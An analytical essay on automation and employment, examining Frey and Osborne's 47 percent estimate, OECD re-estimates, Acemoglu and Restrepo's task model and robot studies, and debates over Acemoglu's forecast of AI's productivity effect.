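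Coelli and Borland attribute most of the gap to PIAAC having only 39 occupational groups. Suppose half the workers in a group belong to an occupation with a score of 0.95 and half to one with a score of 0.35. If the survey questions can't distinguish between the two occupations, everyone in the group gets about 0.65, and the share above 0.7 drops from half to zero. This happens even if workers within each occupation do the same tasks. Coelli and Borland also say the questions don't capture the difference between routine jobs and non-routine manual ones.

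Arntz and colleagues later attributed less of the gap to tasks. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), they wrote that allowing for variation within occupations lowers the US figure from 38 percent to 9, other things equal. By their account, something else explains the drop from 47 to 38. If their comparison relies on the same broad occupational groups, Coelli and Borland's objection still applies to the remaining 29 points.

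The next OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2018), dealt with that problem more directly. They fitted their model to the Canadian part of the survey, which has much more detailed occupation codes, and applied it to workers in 32 countries. They also chose questions that matched the three bottlenecks more closely. They estimated that 14 percent of jobs had a risk of automation above 70 percent, and that another 32 percent had a risk between 50 and 70 percent. They expected the jobs in the second group to change a lot but not disappear.

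Newspapers often compare the 14 percent with Frey and Osborne's 47, but the 14 percent is an average across many countries. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) note in *The Future of Employment Revisited* that the figure for the United States alone was 10 percent. More detailed occupation codes had hardly raised the US figure, so broad groups can't be the whole reason why scoring individual jobs gives such low numbers, though they may still explain much of the first study's result.

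Osborne and Frey replied to both studies in 2018. They observed that the OECD's model was linear and less accurate than theirs at predicting labels withheld from it. But a linear model doesn't necessarily produce low numbers. Coelli and Borland's plain logistic regression put 54 percent of employees above 0.7 when it used the O*NET ratings. The main remaining difference is that the OECD's model uses a handful of survey answers from each worker, while Osborne and Frey's uses nine ratings of each occupation.

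A model with weak information makes predictions close to the average. If the survey answers contained no information about a worker's risk, the model would predict the overall average for everybody, and the share above 0.7 would be zero. Better information spreads the predictions out towards 0 and 1. The accounting firm PwC found this when it used the same survey and Frey and Osborne's scores but chose different predictors. Lippolis reports that PwC's share of high-risk jobs rose as its model became more accurate, and PwC ended with 38 percent for the United States.

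Lorenz and colleagues found that the estimate also depends on the form of the model. Using data on Austrian and German workers from the same survey, they compared models trained on yes-or-no labels with models trained on fractions, as Arntz and colleagues' model was. The yes-or-no models put far more jobs at high risk, even though both kinds allowed for tasks to differ within an occupation.

The OECD study's figure of 14 percent is less reassuring than it sounds. Osborne and Frey point out that the median job in the study had a 48 percent risk. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 0.7, Nedelkoska and Quintini's high-risk share would be 46 percent. This is close to 47 percent partly by coincidence, since the countries and cut-offs differ. But the result still shows how much of the disagreement is about whether jobs in the middle fall just above or just below a cut-off that nobody has justified.

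### How different are two truck drivers?

Osborne and Frey doubted that jobs within an occupation differ enough to matter. They argued that cashiers and taxi drivers do essentially the same work everywhere, and that all truck drivers will be exposed once driverless vehicles arrive. They asked the OECD to publish its results by occupation so that readers could see which truck drivers it considered safe.

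Frey and Osborne are probably right about cashiers, but less so about office jobs, as the figures for bookkeepers' contact with other people suggest. In conference slides with the same title as the OECD study, Quintini (2019) compared average automation risk in other countries with Canada's. Differences within occupations explained as much of the gap as differences in the mix of occupations, so the same job title can evidently cover quite different work in Norway and Slovakia.

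Osborne and Frey's better argument is that firms can remove the variation in tasks within an occupation. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted tractors. Similarly, if new software prevents most invoice disputes, it will also remove most of the meetings a bookkeeper holds with clients to settle them, even though those meetings may make the bookkeeper seem hard to replace. A survey of present tasks cannot show which of them a firm could do without. This considerably weakens the low estimates, because they treat face-to-face contact as protection from automation whether or not the work needs it.

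Osborne and Frey also objected that Arntz and colleagues had used sex, education and income to predict risk. In such a model, a female taxi driver with a doctorate is safer from driverless cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The objection is sound, because a machine that can drive the taxi can replace either of them. Osborne and Frey suggested that the OECD study might have reached a higher figure because it left out such characteristics. For the United States, however, the two studies' figures are 9 and 10 percent, so leaving them out can't have made much difference there.

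Their most basic complaint was that both studies relied on the Oxford labels for all their information about what machines can do. Nedelkoska and Quintini defended their approach by saying that they had 4,656 individual observations instead of 70 data points, GeekWire reported. But the labels for those workers came from Frey and Osborne's occupations, so the larger sample can show how tasks vary but adds no new judgement about what machines can do.

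Lippolis sees a further mismatch between the workshop, which judged whole occupations, and the re-estimates, which apply those judgments to individual workers. No expert looked at an individual bookkeeper's tasks. Occupations whose members often work with others tend to have low scores, and the re-estimates depend on the same being true between two people in one occupation. It may be true, but the data don't test it. If the workshop was wrong about a whole type of work, the re-estimates will be wrong about it too. They give a reason to doubt the 47 percent figure, but they don't independently check the ranking.

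### Asking other experts

In December 2017 and January 2018, Lorenz and colleagues collected new labels by surveying 35 people in Austria, 21 of them machine-learning experts and academics and 14 from companies. They asked whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of about 100 common occupations "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". Frey and Osborne's question concerned all tasks and gave no date, so the survey's percentages are not comparable with their probabilities, but the order of the occupations can be compared.

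| Occupation | Austrian experts answering yes | Oxford label | Frey and Osborne's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 93% | none | 0.98 |
| Cashiers | 90% | 1 | 0.97 |
| Taxi drivers | 76% | 1 | 0.89 |
| Accountants | 63% | 1 | 0.94 |
| Lawyers | 30% | 0 | 0.035 |
| Plumbers | 18% | 0 | 0.35 |
| Waiters | 18% | 0 | 0.94 |
| Hairdressers | 7% | 0 | 0.11 |

A majority of the Austrian experts agreed with the Oxford group's label for each of the seven occupations in the table that had one, including waiters, the only case where the model contradicted the label. The experts also put bookkeeping clerks at the top of their list, and the model had put them almost at the top without having a label for them.

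The agreement supports the two ends of the ranking but provides little evidence about the middle. At least three quarters of the Austrians gave the same answer for only 45 occupations. They were split on accountants, which fits the doubts about that label. They may also have shared some of the Oxford group's blind spots, because most of them came from the same field and Frey and Osborne's paper was already famous.

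The count has no such support. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, a 2022 OECD paper, used new expert ratings of separate skills and abilities and found that even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 percent of those required were highly automatable. The ratings are too old to reflect what language models can do now, and the percentages measure skills and abilities rather than whole jobs. Still, the findings are far from the Oxford group's judgement that machines could already do every task in 37 of 70 occupations. If the group was wrong about most of those 37, then 47 percent is much too high an estimate of the jobs that machines could have taken over completely in 2013, even if bookkeepers do belong near the top of the list.

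## What is Acemoglu's objection to such estimates?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that estimates like Frey and Osborne's would be of little use for predicting employment even if they were exactly right about what machines can do. In a footnote in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), he and his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo of Boston University wrote that such estimates are "not informative about the equilibrium impact of automation" because they ignore how other sectors and occupations will respond.

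In *Robots and jobs*, an earlier column on the same research, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) raised a second problem. Published estimates of the share of jobs at risk then ranged from 9 percent to 57 percent. Whichever was right, there was "no guarantee that firms would replace those workers with robots". That would depend on what automation costs and how far wages change in response to the threat. If workers accept lower pay, for example, a robot may no longer be worth buying.

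### From tasks to jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo reason from a *task model*, which treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of a shirt company, which has to decide who or what will do the design, knitting, accounting and sales. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's version for robots, a share θ of an industry's tasks is technically feasible for robots, and only people can do the rest. A technical advance raises θ.

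Firms then compare costs. The proportion they save by giving a task to a robot is

π = 1 − (R / W) · (γL / γM)

where R is the cost of using a robot, W is a worker's wage, and γM / γL is the number of workers whose output one robot can match. If π is negative, nobody buys the robot. In their calculations, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of three people and saves 30 percent, which means that it costs 2.1 times a worker's wage. If it cost 3.3 times the wage, π would be −0.1 and firms would keep their workers, although θ would be the same.

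When firms do adopt the robots, employment L in the industry changes by approximately

Δ ln L = −Δθ / (1 − θ) + (1/α) · Δ ln Y − (σ + 1/α − 1) · Δ ln P

Here Y is the total output of the local economy and P is the price of the industry's product. The weight of tasks in production, as opposed to buildings and other capital, is α, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between the products of different industries. Each term is one effect:

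- The *displacement effect*, −Δθ / (1 − θ), is always negative. Robots take over tasks that people did.
- The *productivity effect* is positive. Cheaper production raises output and spending, and with them the demand for people in all the tasks that robots can't do.
- The *composition effect* is positive for the automating industry, because its price falls and it grows at the expense of others. For the whole economy it can go either way, depending on whether the growing industries use more or less labour than average.

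The equation omits a fourth effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the *reinstatement effect*. New tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines, and this always raises the demand for labour. They estimate that US employment grew more slowly over the preceding three decades because displacement sped up, reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

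### One task in ten

Suppose an accounting firm employs 100 bookkeepers whose work consists of ten tasks that each take the same amount of time, and software takes over one of them, matching order forms with invoices. Labour per unit of output falls by 10 percent, so 90 bookkeepers can serve the same clients. To keep all 100 busy, the firm needs about 11 percent more business (100/90).

More generally, if machines take over a share *a* of the work, output has to grow by a / (1 − a) to restore employment. Output has to double if machines take over half the work, and no increase is enough if they take over all of it. This last case matters for the 47 percent, because Frey and Osborne's scores refer to complete automation. If firms automated everything bookkeepers do, higher demand for bookkeeping wouldn't bring back any bookkeepers. The new jobs would have to come from other occupations, so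 total employment could recover without helping the people in the high-scoring jobs.

Whether business grows by 11 percent depends largely on how much the software saves. Assume that wages are the firm's only cost and that it passes all savings on to its clients. If the software is 30 percent cheaper than the labour it replaces, the firm's price falls by only 3 percent, and clients seem unlikely to buy 11 percent more bookkeeping in response. If the software costs almost nothing, the price falls by 10 percent, and all 100 bookkeepers keep their jobs as long as clients' total spending stays the same.

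The worst technology for workers is therefore one just cheap enough to replace them, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology. In *Automation*, a review of this literature, Restrepo (2023) concludes that automation lowers a group of workers' real wages and employment only if the savings are small and the workers can't easily move to other tasks. An automation risk of 0.98 doesn't show whether either condition holds.

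### What happened when firms bought robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied what happened to jobs and wages in the United States as firms installed industrial robots from 1990 to 2007, rather than what machines could do. Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that can weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. The term excludes cranes, looms and all software. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers over the period.

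No data showed how many robots each area had, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it from local industries. They divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets, and calculated each zone's exposure to robots:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

The sum covers 19 industries and is adjusted for how fast each one grew. If a tenth of a zone's jobs are in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers, and the other industries added none, the zone's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers.

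American robot purchases would have been a poor guide to the effects of technology, because firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly. A car maker might buy them when unions push up wages, or delay buying them during a recession in Detroit. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all ahead of the United States in robotics. A recession in Detroit can't explain robot purchases in those countries, but a shock that hit the same industry in every rich country could, so they also controlled for Chinese imports, the decline of routine jobs and other trends.

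The table gives their main estimates of what one more robot per thousand workers does.

| | Exposed zone compared with other zones | United States as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population in private employment | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per additional robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

Machinists, assemblers, welders and others in routine manual work lost the most jobs. Employment also fell in construction, shops and personal services, presumably because people who had lost work or wages spent less locally. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain even for people with a master's degree or doctorate.

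The national effects are smaller because some of the benefits of robots go to people in other places. A car plant's robots make cars cheaper for buyers in every state, and its shareholders may live anywhere. Comparing zones can't reveal a gain that all of them share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to add it, which is why they advise more caution about the national figures.

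Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate comes to about 400,000 jobs nationally, compared with about 65 million in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group. In their column, Acemoglu and Restrepo said that even if the world's stock of robots quadrupled by 2025, only a relatively small fraction of US employment would be affected. But this gap doesn't test the Oxford estimate, because welding robots can't keep accounts or drive taxis, and the study ends in 2007, before most of the technology that Frey and Osborne had in mind was in use. Acemoglu and Restrepo's method works only after a technology has been adopted, which makes it more reliable than the Oxford workshop but much less useful to someone choosing a career.

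### Doubts about the American estimates

A weakness of the local estimates is that they depend heavily on car making. The industry's share of local employment explains 67 percent of the differences in exposure between zones, and Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that other shocks to car-making areas might therefore affect their results. However, when they separated robots in car making from those in other industries, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the local employment rate by 0.46 percentage points for car-making robots and 0.37 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error. Zones with high exposure had also followed much the same employment and wage trends as other zones between 1970 and 1990. These checks make it unlikely that the car industry's decline alone explains the local losses.

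Extending the data to 2014 reduces the estimated local job losses by about 40 percent but increases the estimated fall in wages by about as much. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that lower wages may have led employers to rehire some people. Feasibility estimates leave out this kind of adjustment.

The national figures are less well supported. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, criticised the study's 2017 draft in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*. The institute accepts the local estimates as high-quality but objects to the model that turns them into a national total. The model assumes that the economy was at full employment in both 1990 and 2007 and that supply and demand alone set wages, with no role for unions. Yet Acemoglu and Restrepo's own results show unemployment rising in exposed zones, which shouldn't happen if wages adjust so that everyone who wants a job has one.

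This criticism is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the national loss was smaller. The institute concedes that dropping the assumption of full employment could make the loss larger, for instance if robots shift income to wealthy owners who save more of it. In the published version, Acemoglu and Restrepo tried other values for the cost savings, the productivity of robots and several other quantities, and the total hardly changed. These checks didn't test the assumption of full employment, so the figure of 400,000 remains much less certain than the local losses.

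The institute also points out that the effect is small. Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did, according to the published estimates. This is a fair criticism of newspapers that blamed robots more than trade, but it is not an objection to the study.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that investment in computers and other information technology besides robots was, if anything, positively associated with local employment and wages. The Economic Policy Institute concludes from this that automation as a whole has been good for working-class Americans. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead argue that most of this investment isn't automation, because it makes people more productive without taking over their tasks, and so its effects differ from those of robots.

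Neither conclusion follows from the data. A company's spending on information technology can include both a faster computer for an engineer and a program that replaces a payroll clerk, and Restrepo himself counts payroll software as automation. An average that shows no harm could therefore hide job losses among clerks. Office workers make up a large part of Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, so this is a serious gap in the evidence both for and against their estimate.

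### Different results in Germany

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues applied the same method to Germany between 1994 and 2014. Germany uses far more robots than the United States. Areas with greater exposure lost manufacturing jobs but gained as many in services, especially services for other businesses, so total employment didn't fall. In *German Robots* (2017), the same economists had estimated the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot, or roughly 275,000 in all.

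Established German factory workers often stayed with their employer and moved to better-paid tasks in the same plant. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services instead. Workers who had to leave their plant or industry lost a good deal of income.

Economists disagree about why the totals differ. Dauth and colleagues estimate that displacement in Germany was about half as large as in the United States, and find it mainly in areas where unions were weak. Restrepo considers the manufacturing losses per robot comparable in the two countries. He suggests that productivity gains were larger in Germany and more concentrated near the factories, perhaps because companies that build and install robots grew nearby. Either way, robots do not always lead to overall job losses like those in the United States.

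The German result still supports Acemoglu's objection to the Oxford estimate. Robots could weld the same car parts in Germany and in Michigan, so technical feasibility was about the same, but total employment in exposed areas fell in the United States and not in Germany. Nobody could have predicted that difference from a list of automatable occupations.

### Firms that automate and grow

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the finding of job losses. Restrepo cites research on French, Spanish and Danish manufacturers in which the firms that adopted robots increased employment by about 10 percent. He replies that these firms may take business from competitors. If one company grows from 100 workers to 110 while its rivals shrink from 100 to 85, the industry loses five jobs even though the adopter added ten. The French and Spanish studies did find that adopters grew at their competitors'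 expense. Job growth at adopting firms is therefore compatible with an overall loss, but this evidence does not establish that one occurred.

Restrepo finds it harder to explain the results of three other groups of researchers, who studied tax breaks for investment in the United States, subsidies for machinery in Finland and imports of automation equipment in France. All three found that firms hired more people, with no fall in labour's share of income and no shift towards skilled workers. He argues that these investments weren't automation in the task model's sense, because firms were buying machines to make new products or buying more of the equipment they already used.

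This reasoning risks being circular, because if economists call an investment automation only when it displaces workers, no study can ever show that automation doesn't displace workers. Restrepo does have some independent evidence, such as the Finnish firms' buying their machines to make new products. But the economists who studied French imports interpret their own result to mean that the machines did displace labour and that the firms' growth more than made up for it. Restrepo also admits that economists don't yet know what share of workers' tasks firms have automated in the past ten years. Without that figure, it is hard to decide which investments the test should include.

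### What feasibility can still tell us

Acemoglu's objection refutes the popular reading of 47 percent as a forecast of job losses, a reading Frey and Osborne had themselves disclaimed. Such a forecast would require estimates of the cost savings from automation, the response of demand and the new tasks created, and they estimated none of these. The Economic Policy Institute, which disagrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo about almost everything else, also notes that feasibility studies do not estimate total job losses.

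But "not informative" is too strong if it means that feasibility is irrelevant to employment. In the task model, the displacement effect starts with a change in θ, the share of tasks that machines can do, and a feasibility estimate is an attempt to measure that share. Acemoglu later used such scores in his forecast for AI.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's data contain some support for the approach. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels built an index of how much of each industry's work involves tasks that industrial robots can do, and it closely matches the industries where robots spread. Restrepo also describes a study by Michael Webb that scored occupations by comparing their tasks with the text of patents. Occupations with the highest exposure to robots lost about 20 percent of their employment between 1980 and 2010 compared with those with middling exposure. Both results show that knowing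 what machines can do helps to predict which workers they displace, but they do not validate Frey and Osborne's scores, which came from a different method and concern newer technology.

The objection therefore doesn't dispute the Oxford ranking of which jobs can feasibly be automated, but it gives a good reason not to treat that ranking as a forecast of who will lose work first. In the formula for cost savings, a robot saves less when the wage it replaces is lower, and Frey and Osborne's high-scoring occupations tend to be badly paid. If two jobs are equally easy to automate and the machines cost the same, firms have more reason to start with the better-paid one.

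Automation can still harm workers when new jobs appear, and Acemoglu's objection does not imply otherwise. Restrepo describes a study of American telephone operators, most of them young women. Telephone companies mechanised their work city by city between 1920 and 1940. When a city switched over, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The next generation of young women were as likely to have a job as before, because they went into other occupations. But the women who had been operators at the time later had an employment rate 8 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and many of those who found work had to take lower-paid jobs.

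## How does Acemoglu reach his own figure of about 5 percent, and does it hold?

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimated that within ten years US firms could profitably use AI for only about 5 percent of the work people do. This would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total. The paper was published in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

Acemoglu's forecast starts from scores of what machines can do, as do the estimates he criticised. He then considers whether AI is worth paying for and how much it saves, which feasibility estimates leave out. The method is reasonable for the effects it covers, but several of the numbers he put into it now look too low.

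### The sum

Acemoglu multiplies a share of tasks by an average saving. He gets there in four steps:

1. About 20 percent of US labour tasks are exposed to AI. This comes from exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu combined by occupation, weighting each occupation by its share of all wages.
2. Firms could profitably use AI for 23 percent of the exposed tasks. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated this share for computer vision, the technology that lets machines interpret images. For the other 77 percent, the costs would exceed the benefits. Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent, the "about 5 percent" that people quote.
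3. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task, the average from two experiments, one on office writing and one on customer support.
4. Labour makes up only about 53.5 percent of costs in the affected industries, so the saving on total costs is 27 percent of that, or 14.4 percent.

The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over ten years. It refers to *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The first draft had a slightly higher figure of 0.71 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog.

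The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, which connects savings on single tasks to the output of the whole economy. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more with the same resources. Economists don't need to trace where the freed workers and machines go, because in a competitive economy they are worth about as much in their next use as in their last. The theorem works best for small changes, because when a task becomes much cheaper, its share of costs also changes and the product is only a rough guide.

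GDP would grow a little more than productivity, because firms would also invest in new equipment. Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade, or by up to 1.56 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did during earlier automation. He adds that the extra investment doesn't in itself make people better off, since it comes out of consumption.

He thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high. The experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, where success is easy to measure and little depends on context. A bookkeeper's task of matching invoices with orders is probably of this kind. Deciding what to do about a client's odd expenses is harder to learn, because the right answer depends on the client and nobody may ever find out whether the decision was correct. Acemoglu estimated that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy, and assumed that AI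 saves a quarter as much on the others:

0.66 × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53 percent

He calls these assumptions speculative. The "one-quarter" in particular has no measurement behind it.

### A share of wages, not of jobs

The 4.6 percent is a share of tasks, weighted by the wages firms pay for them, but it is often reported as a share of jobs. Even an article from his university, *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, describes the forecast as based on "how many jobs are affected" before correctly citing the share of tasks.

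If AI affected the same share of every worker's tasks, 4.6 percent would be less than two hours of a 40-hour week, and AI would not threaten anyone's whole job. The exposure scores also don't separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks it helps people do. In the experiments behind the 27 percent saving, people still did the work, but faster. If that happened throughout the economy, AI would save 27 percent of 4.6 percent, or about 1.2 percent of all wages.

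Jobs may be at risk even if AI raises productivity only a little, because "so-so" technologies that save little are the worst for workers in Acemoglu's task model. He still doubts that AI will cause large wage losses for particular groups, since exposure to it is spread more evenly across the population than exposure to earlier automation was. But he expects the gap between income from capital and income from work to widen, and women with little education to lose some of their real earnings.

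### Changing the numbers

The inputs are multiplied together, so each one's effect is easy to see. The table changes one input at a time and keeps Acemoglu's values for the others.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour savings of 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% |
| Half of exposed tasks profitable instead of 23% | 1.4% |
| 60% of tasks exposed instead of 20% | 2.0% |
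| AI does the affected tasks for nothing | 2.5% |
| Every exposed task profitable | 2.9% |

Changing any one input to the formula does not produce a boom, so anyone who expects one has to believe that Acemoglu was wrong about at least two inputs or that the formula leaves out something important.

The 23 percent is the weakest input. A computer-vision system usually needs cameras and training on the particular things it inspects, whereas an office can rent a general-purpose chatbot by the month. The share of writing and analysis worth automating with a language model could therefore be much higher than the share of visual inspection worth automating with computer vision.

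AI has also become far cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Answering one question on a PhD-level science test at 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, a small fraction of a cent. Acemoglu considered cheaper computer chips, but his result stayed around 0.9 percent. With prices falling this fast, the cost of running the model can no longer be the reason most exposed tasks are unprofitable to automate.

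Firms still have to pay to connect the model to their records, check its output and reorganise the work, and these costs don't fall 13-fold a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI use was growing fast but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. This suggests that firms could end up using AI for roughly 23 percent of exposed tasks, even if it would be profitable for more.

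The 27 percent saving comes from experiments published in 2023, with much weaker models than those of 2026, so it is probably too low for the same tasks today. But Acemoglu argues that AI will save less on hard tasks, so a saving measured on customer-support chats can't be assumed to apply to everything a manager or a nurse does.

The 20 percent depends on a judgement of what AI can do, as Frey and Osborne's 47 percent did. If Eloundou and colleagues missed half the exposed tasks, Acemoglu's result would be half what it should be.

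### Rival estimates

Economists who use nearly the same formula have reached very different results. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page with a calculator, compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of two other teams. The first is Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also published in 2024. The second is Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), whose *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes three possible paths to 2030. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude.

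| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

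Korinek and colleagues state cost savings as logarithms. The table converts these to percentages, so their columns don't multiply out exactly.

Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. They are more optimistic at every step, and the differences compound. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where two forecasters disagree than for settling who is right.

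The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which are not forecasts, show how much the results depend on the inputs. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme one, nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed. Unlike these scenarios, Acemoglu's calculation does not derive unemployment from productivity.

Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared Acemoglu's forecast with figures based on Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. With the theorem Acemoglu used, the usage data imply that AI adds 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points to productivity growth every year, compared with about 0.06 in his paper. AI reaches 18 to 20 percent of wages in both estimates, so Adhikari attributes the gap to how much AI speeds up work. Laboratory experiments found that people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, whereas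 the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times.

Speed can't explain the whole gap if savings are measured as costs. Somebody who works ten times as fast saves 90 percent of the labour, which is only 3.3 times Acemoglu's 27 percent, while the two estimates are about 16 times apart. Dropping the 23 percent step would multiply the result by another 4.3. Together these two changes give

0.20 × 0.90 × 0.535 = 9.6 percent

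over ten years, or almost one point a year, which is within Adhikari's range. So the disagreement is probably also about whether firms will use AI for nearly all exposed tasks or for less than a quarter of them.

The usage data are also biased, because people bring Claude the tasks it does well and may skip it for similar tasks that need a lot of explanation or checking. A tenfold gain on the tasks people chose to give it doesn't imply a tenfold gain on all exposed work. The usage data therefore probably overstate what current models save, while the early experiments probably understate it.

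*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has an even higher estimate, of 20 percent over ten years. It is based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and on a projection of how much better models will get. The estimate is the product of 19.9 percent of tasks, a productivity gain of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent. But this treats the productivity gain as a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same output, and using 64 percent instead lowers the estimate to about 7 percent. The calculation also doesn't account for whether using AI is profitable, and applying Acemoglu's 23 percent for this would lower the estimate further, to below 2 percent.

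### Science and new tasks

The critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more to the paper's omissions than to its numbers. Its main complaint is that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. He lists four effects, but his 0.66 percent figure includes only two, taking over tasks and helping people with tasks. It excludes improving machines that already do a task and creating new tasks. He also mentions that AI could change how science is done, but sets this aside because "large-scale advances of this sort do not seem likely" within ten years.

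This now looks like a mistake. By early December 2026, when Acemoglu's ten-year period had barely begun, AI had helped resolve many famous open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

It doesn't follow that his productivity forecast is wrong by a similar margin. A proof adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses it, and most inventions also need experiments, factories and permits. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, summarises work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who argues that the research steps that are hard to improve limit what AI can add. Mathematics also fits Acemoglu's own distinction, because although it is hard for people, a computer can check a proof, which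 gives AI the clear measure of success he thinks it needs.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are improving extremely fast, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. The two economists therefore reject the boldest predictions from AI companies but still expect far more growth than Acemoglu does.

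The effect of new tasks is harder to judge. Acemoglu agrees that they could raise productivity more than automation does, but he warns that some will be harmful, such as making deepfakes or addictive social media. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption. Leaving out new tasks therefore probably makes his forecast too low for measured output, but not necessarily too pessimistic about welfare.

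### What Acemoglu said in 2026

In June 2026 Acemoglu still stood by his figures. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, an interview for *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports them as a productivity gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years and profitable automation of about 5 percent of tasks. Acemoglu said that huge gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially everything people can. His formula partly supports this. If AI did every exposed task at no cost, productivity would rise by about 11 percent over the decade, so a much larger gain would have to come from the 80 percent of tasks that are not exposed or from outside the formula.

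In July, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise the estimate. Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically" (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026). He said models had improved faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary firms need had developed slowly. He thought AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might speed up that development within two or three years, which would be "a game-changer". When Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, Acemoglu replied that this would be "an amazing thing" and predicted one or two very good years within an otherwise unremarkable decade.

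According to MIT News, he also told the *Washington Post* that there had been "an acceleration" around the turn of 2026 and that agents were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. That is hard to reconcile with only a small revision. Better agents should increase the exposed share, the savings and perhaps the share of tasks worth automating, and small increases in all three compound. Raising each by half would more than triple the result, to 2.2 percent.

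Productivity statistics can't yet show whether Acemoglu's forecast is right. In March 2026, Imas saw signs of AI in revised US data, as reported in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June, thought that the recent rise in productivity had causes that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect was still small. Acemoglu's forecast implies an effect of about 0.06 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. A small effect so far is consistent with his forecast, but also with the early stage of a much larger change.

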